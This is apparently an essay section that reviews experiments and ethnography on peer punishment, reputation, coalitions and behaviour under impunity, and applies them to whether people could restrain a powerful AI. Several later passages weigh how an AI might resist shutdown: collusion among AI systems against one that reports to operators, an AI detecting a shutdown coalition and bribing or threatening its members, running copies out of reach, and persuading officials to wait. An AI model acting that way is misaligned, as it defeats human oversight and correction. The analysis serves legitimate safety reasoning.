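Withholding cooperation is a poorly targeted punishment in a group because it hurts those who cooperated as well as those who didn't. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter therefore ran a public goods game in 2000 that let players punish individuals. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives their settings as four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Everyone gets 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

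Without punishment, players in public-good games usually contribute about half their tokens at first and almost nothing by the end. Fehr and Gächter added a stage in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's income. This raised cooperation significantly, as Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) report in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*.

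Players also punished when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher could not expect to benefit if the free rider reformed. Engelmann and Nikiforakis say many people are willing to pay to punish even when they can't expect any material gain. This supports Byrnes's view that enforcement relies on people who care about norms for their own sake.

To test how effective punishment has to be, Nikiforakis and Normann put 120 people into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, and varied how many of another player's tokens were destroyed by each token spent on punishment. Out of 20 tokens, players contributed an average of 4.7 when they could not punish, and 8.1, 11.8, 15.9 and 17.0 when each token spent destroyed one, two, three and four tokens. Contributions still declined over time when the damage was one token, stayed roughly level at two, and rose at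 three or four. In the last two rounds, 79% of players contributed nothing when there was no punishment, compared with 6% when the damage was four tokens.

A player who contributes nothing saves 12 tokens compared with contributing everything, so the others must destroy at least 12 of his tokens to make free riding unprofitable. That costs them 12 tokens if each token spent destroys one of his, but only 3 if it destroys four. Players also spent less on punishment when it was more effective, because they needed less of it. In the first five rounds, they spent 230 tokens when each token destroyed one and 70 when it destroyed four. Average earnings per round were 22.8 tokens without punishment, 22.3 when each token spent on punishment destroyed one, and 28.1 when it destroyed four.

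Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied the cost of punishing and the damage it did, using an unusually large and diverse pool of people. They also found that punishment maintained cooperation only when it was cheap for the punisher and did a lot of damage. But earnings in their experiment were lowest in that case, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. The experiments therefore have similar results on when punishment protects cooperation, but different results on whether it leaves players better off overall. Engelmann and Nikiforakis mention that earnings tend to rise as an experiment goes on and players need to punish less, which could reconcile such results.

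These findings matter for the objection from peers because one way to measure an advantage in power is the damage a party can do per unit spent. If an AI becomes harder to hurt, people have to use more resources to do it the same harm. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, punishment that cost the punisher as much as the target still hurt people, but it failed to stop the decline of cooperation. Peer enforcement could therefore become much less effective long before people became powerless.

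Joining together may not fully solve this. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports experiments in which each member of a larger group got a smaller return from a contributed token. In these larger groups, punishment lost much, but not all, of its effect.

The targets in these experiments also could not retaliate, because Nikiforakis and Normann hid who had punished whom. They cite another experiment by Nikiforakis in which players could punish their punishers. Cooperation fell significantly, and groups did worse overall than groups without any punishment. If everyone is too afraid of retaliation to punish a party, that party has some of the freedom it would have if nobody could punish it.

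Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2007), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, gave members of the same group unequal power to punish. Cooperation was about as high as in groups whose members had equal power, provided that punishment was equally effective on average. The stronger members punished more and earned more. This is some evidence that peers can enforce cooperation without being nearly equal in power. But the weaker members could still punish the stronger ones, so we can learn little from the experiment about a player whom the others can't punish without losing too much themselves.

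Punishment can also work on artificial agents. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) studied populations of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that adjust their behaviour to get more reward. Agents cooperated more when they could punish their own partners. They cooperated even more when bystanders could punish instead, but the population received more total reward when partners did the punishing. Sanctions can therefore shape an AI's behaviour without anything like human shame, as long as other agents can reduce something it is trying to get.

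### When peers punish good conduct

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that people often also punished those who had cooperated. In some places players punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some groups, this antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. In *Human nature the world over not so fast*, the journalist Sharon Begley reports that average contributions ranged from 90% in the most cooperative group to 29% in the least.

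The threshold calculation shows why this is so damaging. Punishment deters free riding only if free riders fare worse than contributors. If both can expect the same fine, a selfish player should ignore it and keep his tokens. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a related problem in an experiment with 950 people. One player decided whether to share $20, knowing that another could take away $5 or $10 of it whatever the decision. In some versions the punisher also received a bonus for doing so. This gave punishers a reason to fine even players who shared, and it destabilised cooperation.

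Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) suggest that people who punish contributors are mostly retaliating in advance for punishment they expect, rather than taking revenge on those they suspect of having punished free riders earlier. In their experiment, players had many opportunities to punish one after another, and at the first opportunity they showed no sign of punishing people more cooperative than themselves. The usual experiment gives only one opportunity, so a free rider who expects a fine has to strike at the same time or not at all. Hobbes thought that people of equal strength attack each other for much the same reason. If this is right, some of this antisocial punishment may result from the rules of the experiment, and giving people a chance to punish back later might reduce it.

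Antisocial punishment would still be harmful in that case, since people outside the laboratory often have good reason to strike first too. Theoretical models had generally left it out. When Rand and Nowak added it to an evolutionary model of a public goods game that players could choose not to join, evolution favoured it, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation.

Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Sixteen groups are too few to establish causation, but the pattern counts somewhat against the view that peer enforcement alone explains human moderation. People who can hurt one another may use that power to protect contributors or to punish them, and their choice seems to depend on the norms they already have. A gang can punish a member for talking to the police as effectively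 as a village can punish a thief. AI systems able to sanction one another might likewise punish one that reported the others to its human operators.

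## Reputation, exclusion and coalitions against the strong

A victim can retaliate only if she knows who harmed her, can reach him and is strong enough to hurt him. Much of what deters people in everyday life is how third parties would respond. A builder who cheats one customer may lose ten others who have never met him but have heard about it. They act on his reputation, which is what third parties believe about his past conduct.

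Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Stern-Judging* credits the first evolutionary model of it to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In a simple version, each player has one chance per round to help a stranger, and relies on a different stranger for help. The helper loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is greater than c. No two players meet twice, so nobody can repay anyone directly. Players help every stranger except those they know to have refused help to others. The probability that a player knows a stranger's record is q.

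A player who always helps gets b − c per round. A player who never helps saves the cost, but anyone who knows his record turns him away, so he gets (1 − q)b. Helping pays better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b.

Suppose a lift to hospital costs the driver 2 and is worth 10 to the passenger. The threshold is then 2/10, or 0.2. If one stranger in ten knows a player's record, he earns 9 a round by refusing and 8 by helping, so he should refuse. If three in ten know it, he earns only 7 by refusing, so he should help. Gossip can raise the share who know his record from one in ten to three in ten, because it tells people about acts they did not see.

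The relevant benefit is how much other people's help is worth to the player who is deciding. If a player becomes so capable that a stranger's help is worth only 2.5 to it, while helping still lowers its payoff by 2, its threshold rises to 0.8. Once the help is worth less than 2, a selfish player has no reason to earn a good reputation, even if everyone knows its record.

A bystander who refuses to help a cheat saves c, so this sanction costs her nothing, unlike the fines in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment. But other people may notice only that she refused, and hold it against her. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes a social norm as two rules, one for how to treat people with a given reputation and one for how to revise a reputation after each act. Under the norm called stern judging, you gain a good reputation by refusing to help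 someone with a bad one, and a bad reputation by helping him. This protects the bystander only if the people who judge her know what the cheat did. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that earlier models neglected the possibility that those judges lack information too.

### Leaving for someone better

People who can choose their partners can also punish an offender by leaving him for someone better. The threat is credible because the person who leaves expects to gain. The offender loses the difference in value between the partner who left and the best replacement he can find, so he loses most when potential replacements have also heard what he did.

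In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2012) retells a case that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of central Congo. Mbuti men hunt by setting their nets in a long arc while the women drive animals towards them. Cephu, an unpopular man who headed three or four families, secretly moved his net in front of the others and speared the first animal to run out. The other hunters mocked him and called a meeting, where he said he deserved a better place in the line because he was a chief. Another headman quietly told him that if he was too important to stay on equal terms, he could leave. His group was too small to hunt well alone. Cephu apologised and gave up the meat, and later that evening somebody brought him food.

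Nobody had to hurt Cephu or even shout to win the argument. The headman's suggestion was a threat only because Cephu could not feed his family alone.

A comparison of many societies fits this reading. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* found that damage to reputation was a more common punishment in more equal societies and in those that did not store food, perhaps because people who rely on their neighbours for today's meal have more to lose from a bad name. This was the opposite of its hypothesis, which was that such punishment would be more common in large, stratified communities that store food. Fines and other material penalties were more common where people stored food or kept livestock. These are correlations, but we would expect them if exclusion loses its force over people who can provide for themselves.

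Partner choice also works poorly against people others want to keep. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, describes a village leader in the Kalahari who grew selfish as he aged. For months the landowners and younger villagers tried to depose him, mostly by complaining about how much tea and sugar he consumed in secret. Each time his standing was about to reach a new low, he regained his influence by killing a large animal and sharing the meat, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could remove him. A very useful AI might likewise be hard to abandon, even for people who had good reason to distrust it.

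### Coalitions against would-be rulers

The strongest member of a group can often take what he wants without anybody choosing him. In most primate species that live in groups with several males, one male fights his way to the top and gets the best access to food and mates. Mobile foragers have no such male. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that this is because the rest of the band unites against anyone who tries to become one. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. The band starts by ridiculing the man or ignoring his orders, then moves on to openly criticizing, shunning, expelling and, if all else fails, killing him.

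The early steps are common. Wiessner describes two Ju/'hoansi men who kept acting like big shots. Jokes did not stop them, so over the following days people turned to harsh criticism. People refused to share meat with one of the men, who left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave away the meat. The Ju/'hoansi criticised people they regarded as strong or influential about twice as often as average members of the community, and those people usually took it with good humour.

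For the last step, Boehm drew on a survey of 50 foraging societies, chosen from more than 150 that he considered similar to those of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. In a comment on Guala's article, he counted 24 societies with reports of capital punishment. The most common reason, reported in 11 societies, was intimidating the group through sorcery. Repeated murder was a reason in five, other tyrannical behaviour in three, and cheating when sharing meat in only one. Boehm concluded that the main targets were people who tried to dominate the rest.

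The survey has serious limits. Boehm warned that it contained too many Inuit and Australian societies, which might exaggerate the role of sorcery. It probably also misses many executions, because colonial governments treated them as murder and people kept quiet about them. It counts societies in which an ethnographer reported at least one type of case, so it doesn't show how often bullies were killed. The sorcery cases are ambiguous. Some of the accused may have terrorised their neighbours, but a frightened group can just as easily blame a friendless old man for an illness. The survey is good evidence that foragers in many places could kill a dangerous member of their own group, and weaker evidence that fear of being killed restrained ambitious men.

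In six of ten societies that Boehm examined more closely, the band chose a close relative of a condemned man to ambush and kill him. This made the attack safer, and it prevented a feud, because the person most likely to avenge the death had caused it. In another society everybody took part, so that nobody could tell whose blow had been fatal. When a band planned less carefully, other people could be hurt or killed. In one case Boehm cites, a Bushman shot a serial killer with poisoned arrows while the killer was awake. Before the poison took effect, the killer wounded a woman and killed her husband.

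### Whether executions made people less aggressive

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks such killings changed human nature. His 2021 paper, *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, builds on Boehm's proposal that bands of weaker men began to kill violent leaders. In his account, hot-tempered bullies then left fewer descendants. A coalition that could kill the most frightening man in the group could also kill anyone else, so it became dangerous to be selfish or to defy the group's norms. Over thousands of generations, people became tamer and more cooperative.

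His evidence for taming comes mainly from bones. Animals bred for docility also tend to develop shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Morocco about 315,000 years ago, already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Direct evidence about fighting is less clear. One comparison of skulls found healed or fatal injuries in about 5% of both early modern humans and Neanderthals, but it is hard to tell whether an injury came from a rival's blow or a wounded animal's kick.

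Chimpanzees are a problem for this hypothesis because they also gang up on members of their own group, yet still have alpha males. Wrangham examined 13 severe attacks, and the alpha was an attacker in six and a victim in only three. The attacks usually grew out of a fight that had already begun, and the male who led the gang became or remained alpha. Chimpanzees do seem to plan raids on neighbouring groups, but there every outsider is a target, so the raiders don't have to agree on one. To plan a killing within their own group, they would have to agree on a victim and on who would take part without alerting the victim or his friends, and Wrangham thinks this takes language.

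Another explanation is that weapons made killing a strong man less risky. Strength does not protect a man from a spear in the back or a poisoned arrow, and among foragers every adult man owns weapons. But people were making sophisticated spears by 400,000 years ago, well before the first signs of taming, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, therefore doubts that weapons explain why the change happened in our species and not in others. This is a reasonable objection to weapons as the original cause, but it does not affect the claim that weapons shrink the gap between a strong man and a weak one today, and Wrangham accepts that they make killing less risky.

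Wrangham's own hypothesis has a timing problem too, because it requires our ancestors to have had sophisticated language before they became tame. Nobody has explained why they would have developed it when the Neanderthals did not. Nor has anyone worked out formally when killing an alpha would benefit his subordinates, who might lose a useful fighter. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, quote Wrangham's admission that we cannot measure how often people executed one another in the Pleistocene. They argue that people who could talk might have excluded bullies from food and company without killing them. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that exclusion works against a violent man without the threat of execution. He responds similarly to theories in which women chose gentler mates or hunters chose gentler companions, since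 a violent male could take by force what others refused him.

Even if Wrangham is right about the past, the selection he describes acted against reactive aggression, the impulse to lash out when provoked. The executioners used planned aggression, and they survived. People would then have inherited calmer tempers and a greater fear of breaking norms, but not necessarily a reluctance to harm others when they can do it without risk to themselves. The worry about a capable AI is much more about planned harm than reactive aggression.

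### What people do outside the laboratory

The experiments with public goods games suggest that many individuals will pay to punish a stranger. Guala accepts that this desire is real but argues that groups outside the laboratory sustain cooperation by other means. In most experiments, punishers can express disapproval only by paying to destroy someone's earnings, and the rules protect them from revenge. In small societies without a state, individual revenge tends to start feuds, so people prefer gossip, avoidance and joint action, which place very little burden on each person.

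Wiessner's records are the best test of this. She analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi from 1974 and the 1990s, and found criticism of someone's conduct in 171 of them and praise in only 22. Of the 171 cases of criticism, 22% were mockery or joking, 41% were outright complaints, 35% were harsh criticism and only 2% involved violence. Groups of three or more did the criticising in 128 cases. They got a visible response more often than individuals did, although everyone present took part in only a third of the group cases.

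Critics rarely suffered for punishing others. Leaving aside disputes between two people, Wiessner examined 124 cases and found that 11 had bad consequences for those who punished, mostly tense or broken relations. None of the 11 was about sharing food or free riding. But the offender visibly reformed or promised to in only 18 cases. She attributes the low risk to critics to several customs. Men let women raise complaints that might otherwise lead to a fight between men, and anyone may stay out of a quarrel. Equality also matters, because a community in which anybody can criticise anybody is unlikely to produce a despot who can take revenge. The critics' safety thus depends on the equality that their punishment helps to maintain, and someone who became powerful enough to frighten them might be hard to bring back down.

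Several researchers think Guala understates the burden on people who punish. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues point to the Aranda of Australia, whose elders sent young men to execute wrongdoers. In two recorded cases, relatives who thought the execution unjust killed the executioners. Among the Turkana, East African herders who have no central government, men may beat a member of their age group who shows cowardice in a raid, even if he has not personally harmed them. Punishing him takes time and can damage friendships.

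This disagreement is partly about words. Bowles and colleagues call punishment "costly" whenever the punisher loses more by it than she personally gains, however small the amount. Suppose that reforming a thief is worth 5 units to a band of 25 people, or 0.2 to each member. A member who loses 0.5 by rebuking the thief makes only a small sacrifice, but the rebuke still counts as costly punishment. Both sides agree that punishments requiring larger sacrifices are usually collective. Guala also agrees that punitive feelings are real and help to sustain the institutions that punish. His critique is therefore compatible with Byrnes's point that enforcement relies on people who care about norms, but it suggests that those people rarely confront a dangerous offender alone.

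Studies of everyday life in modern societies suggest the same. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) collected reports of 1,507 norm violations from 257 people. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip if they had less power or the violation was severe. A field experiment, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016), found that people did not punish strangers more for serious violations than for minor ones, whether by confronting them or by withholding help. They worried more about counter-punishment when the violation was serious.

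These results suggest that direct enforcement weakens as the offender becomes more dangerous, which is troubling for anyone who hopes that peers will restrain the strong. Christopher von Rueden and Michael Gurven, also replying to Guala, describe an extreme case among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Nobody punished a man for his first murder, and after his second, a different community with more influential men sentenced him to a public whipping. His uninvolved neighbours were unwilling to risk his retaliation.

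Von Rueden and Gurven also show that joint punishment can fall on the weak. A low-status Tsimane man who had quarrelled with his neighbour and his son-in-law moved away for a few months. The day after he left, the neighbour harvested his crop and the son-in-law burned down his house. They had relatives in the village to back them and he had few allies, so they did not expect him to retaliate. Whom it is safe to punish depends on numbers and connections, and foragers restrain bullies because a bully usually has fewer friends than the rest of the band.

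### What a coalition needs

Hobbes thought the weak could always kill the strong by stealth or by joining forces. The forager cases show that this requires people to agree to act together, keep the plan from the target for long enough, and then do damage that he can't withstand. Each step would be harder against an opponent that sees, thinks and acts much faster than they do.

A coalition is most vulnerable while it is forming. In a model that Bowles and colleagues describe, potential punishers first signal that they are willing, and act only when enough others have signalled too, so that no one faces the offender alone. But if ten people are needed and the offender notices the third signal, it can threaten or bribe those three, or turn the others against them, before the tenth has heard of the plan. Some of the Ju/'hoansi coalitions took months to build. A capable AI that handled much of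 a society's communication could respond in minutes and make each member a different offer.

People would not have to build a coalition from nothing, however, because governments, courts and armies already exist as coalitions with procedures for acting against an offender. People could also agree in advance on what would trigger a shutdown, so that the slow part of the decision was done before a crisis began. That would help only if they recognised the trigger when it came and the AI had not persuaded the responsible officials to wait.

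A coalition needs secrecy only when its target could act on a warning. The hunters confronted Cephu openly at the meeting, and he still had to give in. Foragers ambush a killer in his sleep because he could strike first if he knew. An AI would not need to sleep, and it might infer a plan from changes in travel, purchases or messages without reading an explicit threat. People could still meet in a room without devices, but they would find it much harder to hide preparations to disconnect data centres in several countries. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could also do more with a short warning, because an hour's notice would give it the equivalent of more than four days' thought.

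Doing enough damage is a separate problem. A poisoned arrow works on a strong man because he has only one body, which is as vulnerable as anyone else's. If people switch off one instance of an AI while copies run elsewhere, they may only reveal their intentions. They would have to disable most of the copies at about the same time, or cut off something that all of them needed. Even a successful attack may take time to work, as it did with the poisoned killer, and a faster opponent can do more in that time.

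However fast an AI thinks, it still needs electricity and working hardware. An AI that discovered a plot at once could still be unable to stop it if people controlled its power supply and it had no other source. Other AI systems might also be fast enough to help people, if they took people's side. Speed therefore protects an AI much less when it runs in a few buildings maintained by human staff than when it has already spread to places its opponents cannot reach.

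## How people behave when others cannot punish them

Premise 2 of the objection is that peer enforcement explains a large part of human moderation. We can estimate how large by looking at what people do when others lose the power to punish them. Economists create this situation in the laboratory with small sums of money, and a few laws, wars and constitutions have had a similar effect on a larger scale. These cases measure only the effect of sanctions that people currently expect, not the effect of past sanctions that shaped their character.

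### Dividing money with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10, with a responder. If she accepts, both get what he suggested, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Refusing is a way to punish the proposer, and the less he offers, the more he loses for each dollar she gives up. Refusing an even split costs each of them $5, while refusing an offer of $2 costs her $2 and him $8. This four-to-one ratio is the same as that of the strongest punishment in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment.

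A purely selfish proposer may therefore make a generous offer. If he offers x and the responder accepts with probability p(x), he can expect to earn

p(x) × (10 − x).

Suppose a proposer in a $10 ultimatum game knows that half of responders would accept $2, 95% would accept $4 and everyone would accept $5. He would keep $4 on average by offering $2, $5.70 by offering $4 and $5 by offering $5. He should therefore offer $4, even though he doesn't care about the responder.

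The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's veto, so a selfish player should give nothing. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games with real money. Proposers who faced a veto offered nearly half on average, while dictators gave a little under a quarter. About a fifth of the dictators who divided $10 gave nothing, and another fifth gave half. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 made no difference. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain the offers in the ultimatum game.

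Their dictators were fairly typical. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave 28% of the money on average, though 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. If we treat a fair offer as a kind of restraint, roughly half of that restraint remains when the recipient cannot veto the offer.

That estimate depends heavily on the details of the game. In most dictator games the experimenter can see who gave what, and a student may not want a professor to think badly of her. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) used a double-blind procedure, so neither the recipients nor the experimenters could tell what any particular dictator gave. Giving fell by about half, and 64% of dictators gave nothing. Many people had apparently given more in the usual games because someone could see their choice, even though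 that person was not going to punish them.

In dictator games, people give more when they know something about the recipient. Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify their recipients, who told them a little about themselves but could not identify the dictators. The average gift rose to 52% of the money, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, dictators who knew the recipient's family name gave 27% instead of 18%, but names made no difference to offers in the ultimatum game. Recipients gained no power in either experiment, so fear of punishment cannot explain the larger gifts. Perhaps names mattered less in the ultimatum game because the recipient's veto already gave proposers a reason to be generous.

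### Giving less and taking more

Giving is an imperfect measure of restraint, because a person who keeps money that an experimenter has just handed her has done nothing terrible. When Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) made dictators earn the money first and kept their choices secret from everyone, about 95% gave nothing, but most people would say they were entitled to keep their earnings. The objection from peers is about whether people harm others when they can do so safely. A game in which the dictator can take money comes closer to testing that.

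John List (2007) gave each player $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to share. In the ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave the recipient something. When they could also take up to $1 from the recipient, only 35% gave anything. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything and most took something. Dictators could still give in every version, so a stable concern for the recipient does not easily explain the change. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) got similar results, and suggested that people give in the usual game partly because giving seems expected when the only choice is how much to give.

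Engel reported that an option to take did not significantly affect giving across the experiments he pooled. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and found that the option substantially reduced giving, although most of his other results held up. This makes the average gift of 28% less reassuring, because people outside the laboratory are rarely limited to giving.

But List also ran a version in which both players had worked for their money. About two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, though they could have taken the other player's earnings without penalty. This is much closer to restraint than giving away a windfall is. Many people who show little generosity still seem to respect what others have earned, even when nothing forces them to.

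Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) found that people also behave worse when they have an excuse not to know what they are doing. In one version of their experiment, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. About 74% chose the even split. In another version, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but a coin toss had decided which choice gave the recipient $5 and which gave her $1. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. When the coin toss had produced the same payoffs as in the first version, only 38% of dictators chose the even split.

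Nobody could punish the dictators in either version, so about half of the people who might have been fair were apparently restrained by something other than fear of punishment or a steady concern for the recipient. They may have wanted to avoid *knowingly* hurting her. This restraint is real, but it does little to protect people whose losses a powerful party can easily avoid learning about.

Generosity also differs between societies, although researchers disagree about how. *Social preferences across different populations* reports evidence that people in societies with more trade make larger offers in both games. Engel found that dictators gave more in less developed countries, which usually have less trade. At least one of these patterns probably depends on which societies and experiments the researchers included.

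### Diplomats and parking fines

Dictator games last a few minutes, and the players know that someone is studying them. New York's parking rules unintentionally created a similar test that lasted five years. Diplomats at the United Nations have immunity, so the city could ticket their cars but could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar jobs in the same part of town.

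The number of unpaid parking tickets per diplomat varied widely by country. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 each per year, about one for every working day. Twenty-two countries averaged roughly zero, including Norway, Japan, Canada and Colombia. A few of the 22 had paid their fines, and the smallest missions may have managed with the two legal parking spaces that each mission gets. But Japan had 47 diplomats who were all free to ignore the rules, and two spaces are unlikely to explain their low average.

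In late 2002 New York City gained the right to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. It first did this to cars from 30 countries, as a warning to the others. Unpaid violations almost immediately fell by about 98%.

| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
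| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 29 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 47 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Enforcement accounted for nearly all of the Kuwaiti diplomats' restraint about parking, and for none that we can measure among the Norwegians. The 98% figure mostly reflects the worst offenders, because they had the most tickets to begin with. It doesn't mean that enforcement accounts for 98% of people's restraint in general.

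Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with a standard index of corruption in each country. They estimate that moving from a score like Nigeria's to one like Norway's would reduce unpaid tickets by about 80%, and the relationship holds after they adjust for national income. It also holds for blocking fire hydrants and double-parking in narrow streets, so it is not limited to trivial offences. The index is still far from a perfect guide, since Kuwait scored better than most countries on corruption but was the worst offender.

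Immunity would not really have removed enforcement if diplomats faced punishment at home, but Fisman and Miguel found little sign that they did. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, and few of those were about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not go home any sooner. A former city official recalled that missions rarely if ever punished anybody for parking tickets. This evidence can't fully settle the matter, because a diplomat who behaved well to avoid trouble at home would leave no record of punishment.

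Countries that received American economic aid had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries. Fisman and Miguel suggest that aid creates goodwill. But aid also gives the donor leverage, and a government that depended on aid might have told its staff to behave. The two explanations would have very different implications for the objection, and the parking records cannot show which is right.

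Violations increased the longer diplomats stayed in New York, perhaps because they learned that nothing happened to offenders. Fisman and Miguel describe the increase as 8.4% for each additional month, but their regression uses the logarithm of the number of months, so the coefficient implies an increase of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles. The increase was proportionally faster for diplomats from less corrupt countries, at about 11% per doubling for a country with Norway's score and 4% for one with Nigeria's. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a version of the analysis that followed each diplomat separately. Diplomats from countries like Norway also still had very few tickets, because they started from almost none. So there is some evidence that good habits weaken without enforcement, but not that they disappeared within a posting of a few years.

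However, a convenient parking space was worth only a few dollars and some time, and nearly all the diplomats gave it up when threatened with losing their number plates. We can't infer from this how many would have resisted stealing a million dollars if immunity had protected them.

### Seven months without police

On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark dissolved the country's police. According to The Copenhagen Post (2014), they arrested 1,967 officers and sent them to camps in Germany, where more than 90 died. Local authorities set up an unarmed watch corps, but it could do little unless it caught an offender in the act. Police are ordinary people who jointly enforce rules on behalf of others, so without them a large part of peer enforcement is gone, although neighbours, employers and victims remain.

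Andenaes (1966) reports in *General Prevention* that Copenhagen had about ten robberies a year in 1939 and ten a month in 1943. After the German occupiers arrested the Danish police in 1944, the number rose to more than a hundred a month. Thefts reported to insurance companies rose at least tenfold. Courts gave much heavier sentences to the few offenders they tried, but this did not make up for the low risk of getting caught.

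Embezzlement and fraud did not seem to increase much. Andenaes points out that once such a crime is discovered, it is usually obvious who did it. A cashier who emptied the till in October 1944 could still lose his job at once and expect a trial when the police returned after the war, while a robber in a blacked-out street could reasonably hope never to be identified. This fits two of the conditions for peer enforcement, that others can trace your acts to you and that you will meet again. The comparison is imperfect because people trusted with money may differ from robbers in other ways.

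The figures need more caution than they usually get. Danmarks Statistik's *Kriminalstatistik 1944* (1947), the official account, has no count of reported crimes for that year because the police districts had not sent in their returns. Convictions fell from about 14,100 in 1943 to 11,730 in 1944 because there was hardly anyone to investigate crimes. Danmarks Statistik assumed that crime had risen but said the available material could not establish this. The evidence for the tenfold increases therefore comes from other records.

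Trolle (1945), a Copenhagen prosecutor who took over some of the work of the missing police, warns in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police") that much of what happened was closely tied to the occupation. For example, robbers claimed to be acting for the resistance, which made it harder for the public to tell crime from patriotism. His outline of the last two months also mentions more crimes and more killings but fewer robberies, so robberies did not keep rising throughout the period.

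Robberies had already risen twelvefold before the police were arrested, from ten a year to ten a month. Shortages, blackouts and illegal guns presumably explain much of that rise, and they were still present in late 1944. The next jump was so sudden that the loss of the police very likely caused a good part of it, but we do not know how large a part.

Danes also feared a wave of rapes that autumn. In *Forråelsen*, a history of crime during the occupation, Bak finds no evidence of one in the crime statistics or other sources. Many victims never reported rapes, and fewer would have done so when there were no detectives, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that there was no wave. Bak adds that the watch corps partly replaced the police as a deterrent, and that the Germans deported more than 400 people they regarded as antisocial or habitual criminals. Both would have kept crime down.

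A similar case to the Danish one occurred in Liverpool in 1919. When nearly half the city's police went on strike, looting began within a day and spread to about 400 shops before soldiers and outside police restored order. Conversely, the University of Gothenburg's *With a focus on deterrence the first police force was a success* describes a study that found violent crime in London fell significantly after the city founded its professional force in 1829.

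Andenaes notes that nobody recorded who committed the additional crimes in Liverpool and Copenhagen. A few established criminals may have become much busier, or many people may have broken the law for the first time. The Swedish psychiatrist Olof Kinberg studied the French Revolution and other upheavals and thought established criminals committed most of the crimes, with some help from people who had been potential criminals all along. If he was right, most of Copenhagen's residents went on respecting other people's property without any police to make them.

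### Giving people more power

Parking immunity and the loss of the police removed punishment but gave nobody command over others. Psychologists and economists have tried to study command directly. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive, and the followers had no say. A leader could choose a division that was good for the group or one that raised the leader's own income but lowered the group's total.

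The first study, with 478 people, varied how many followers leaders had and how wide a range of options they could choose from. More followers and more options each led to more corrupt choices. Followers could not punish a leader in any version, so differences in impunity do not explain this effect. Temptation may explain part of it, because a leader with more followers has more people to take from. A powerful party outside the laboratory would also have more people to take from.

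A second study of 240 people followed leaders over time. Bendahan and colleagues found the most corruption among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone. People who scored higher on a measure of honesty made less corrupt choices at first, but power still made them more corrupt as the game went on. The testosterone result comes from one fairly small study, so it would be unwise to rely on it until somebody repeats it.

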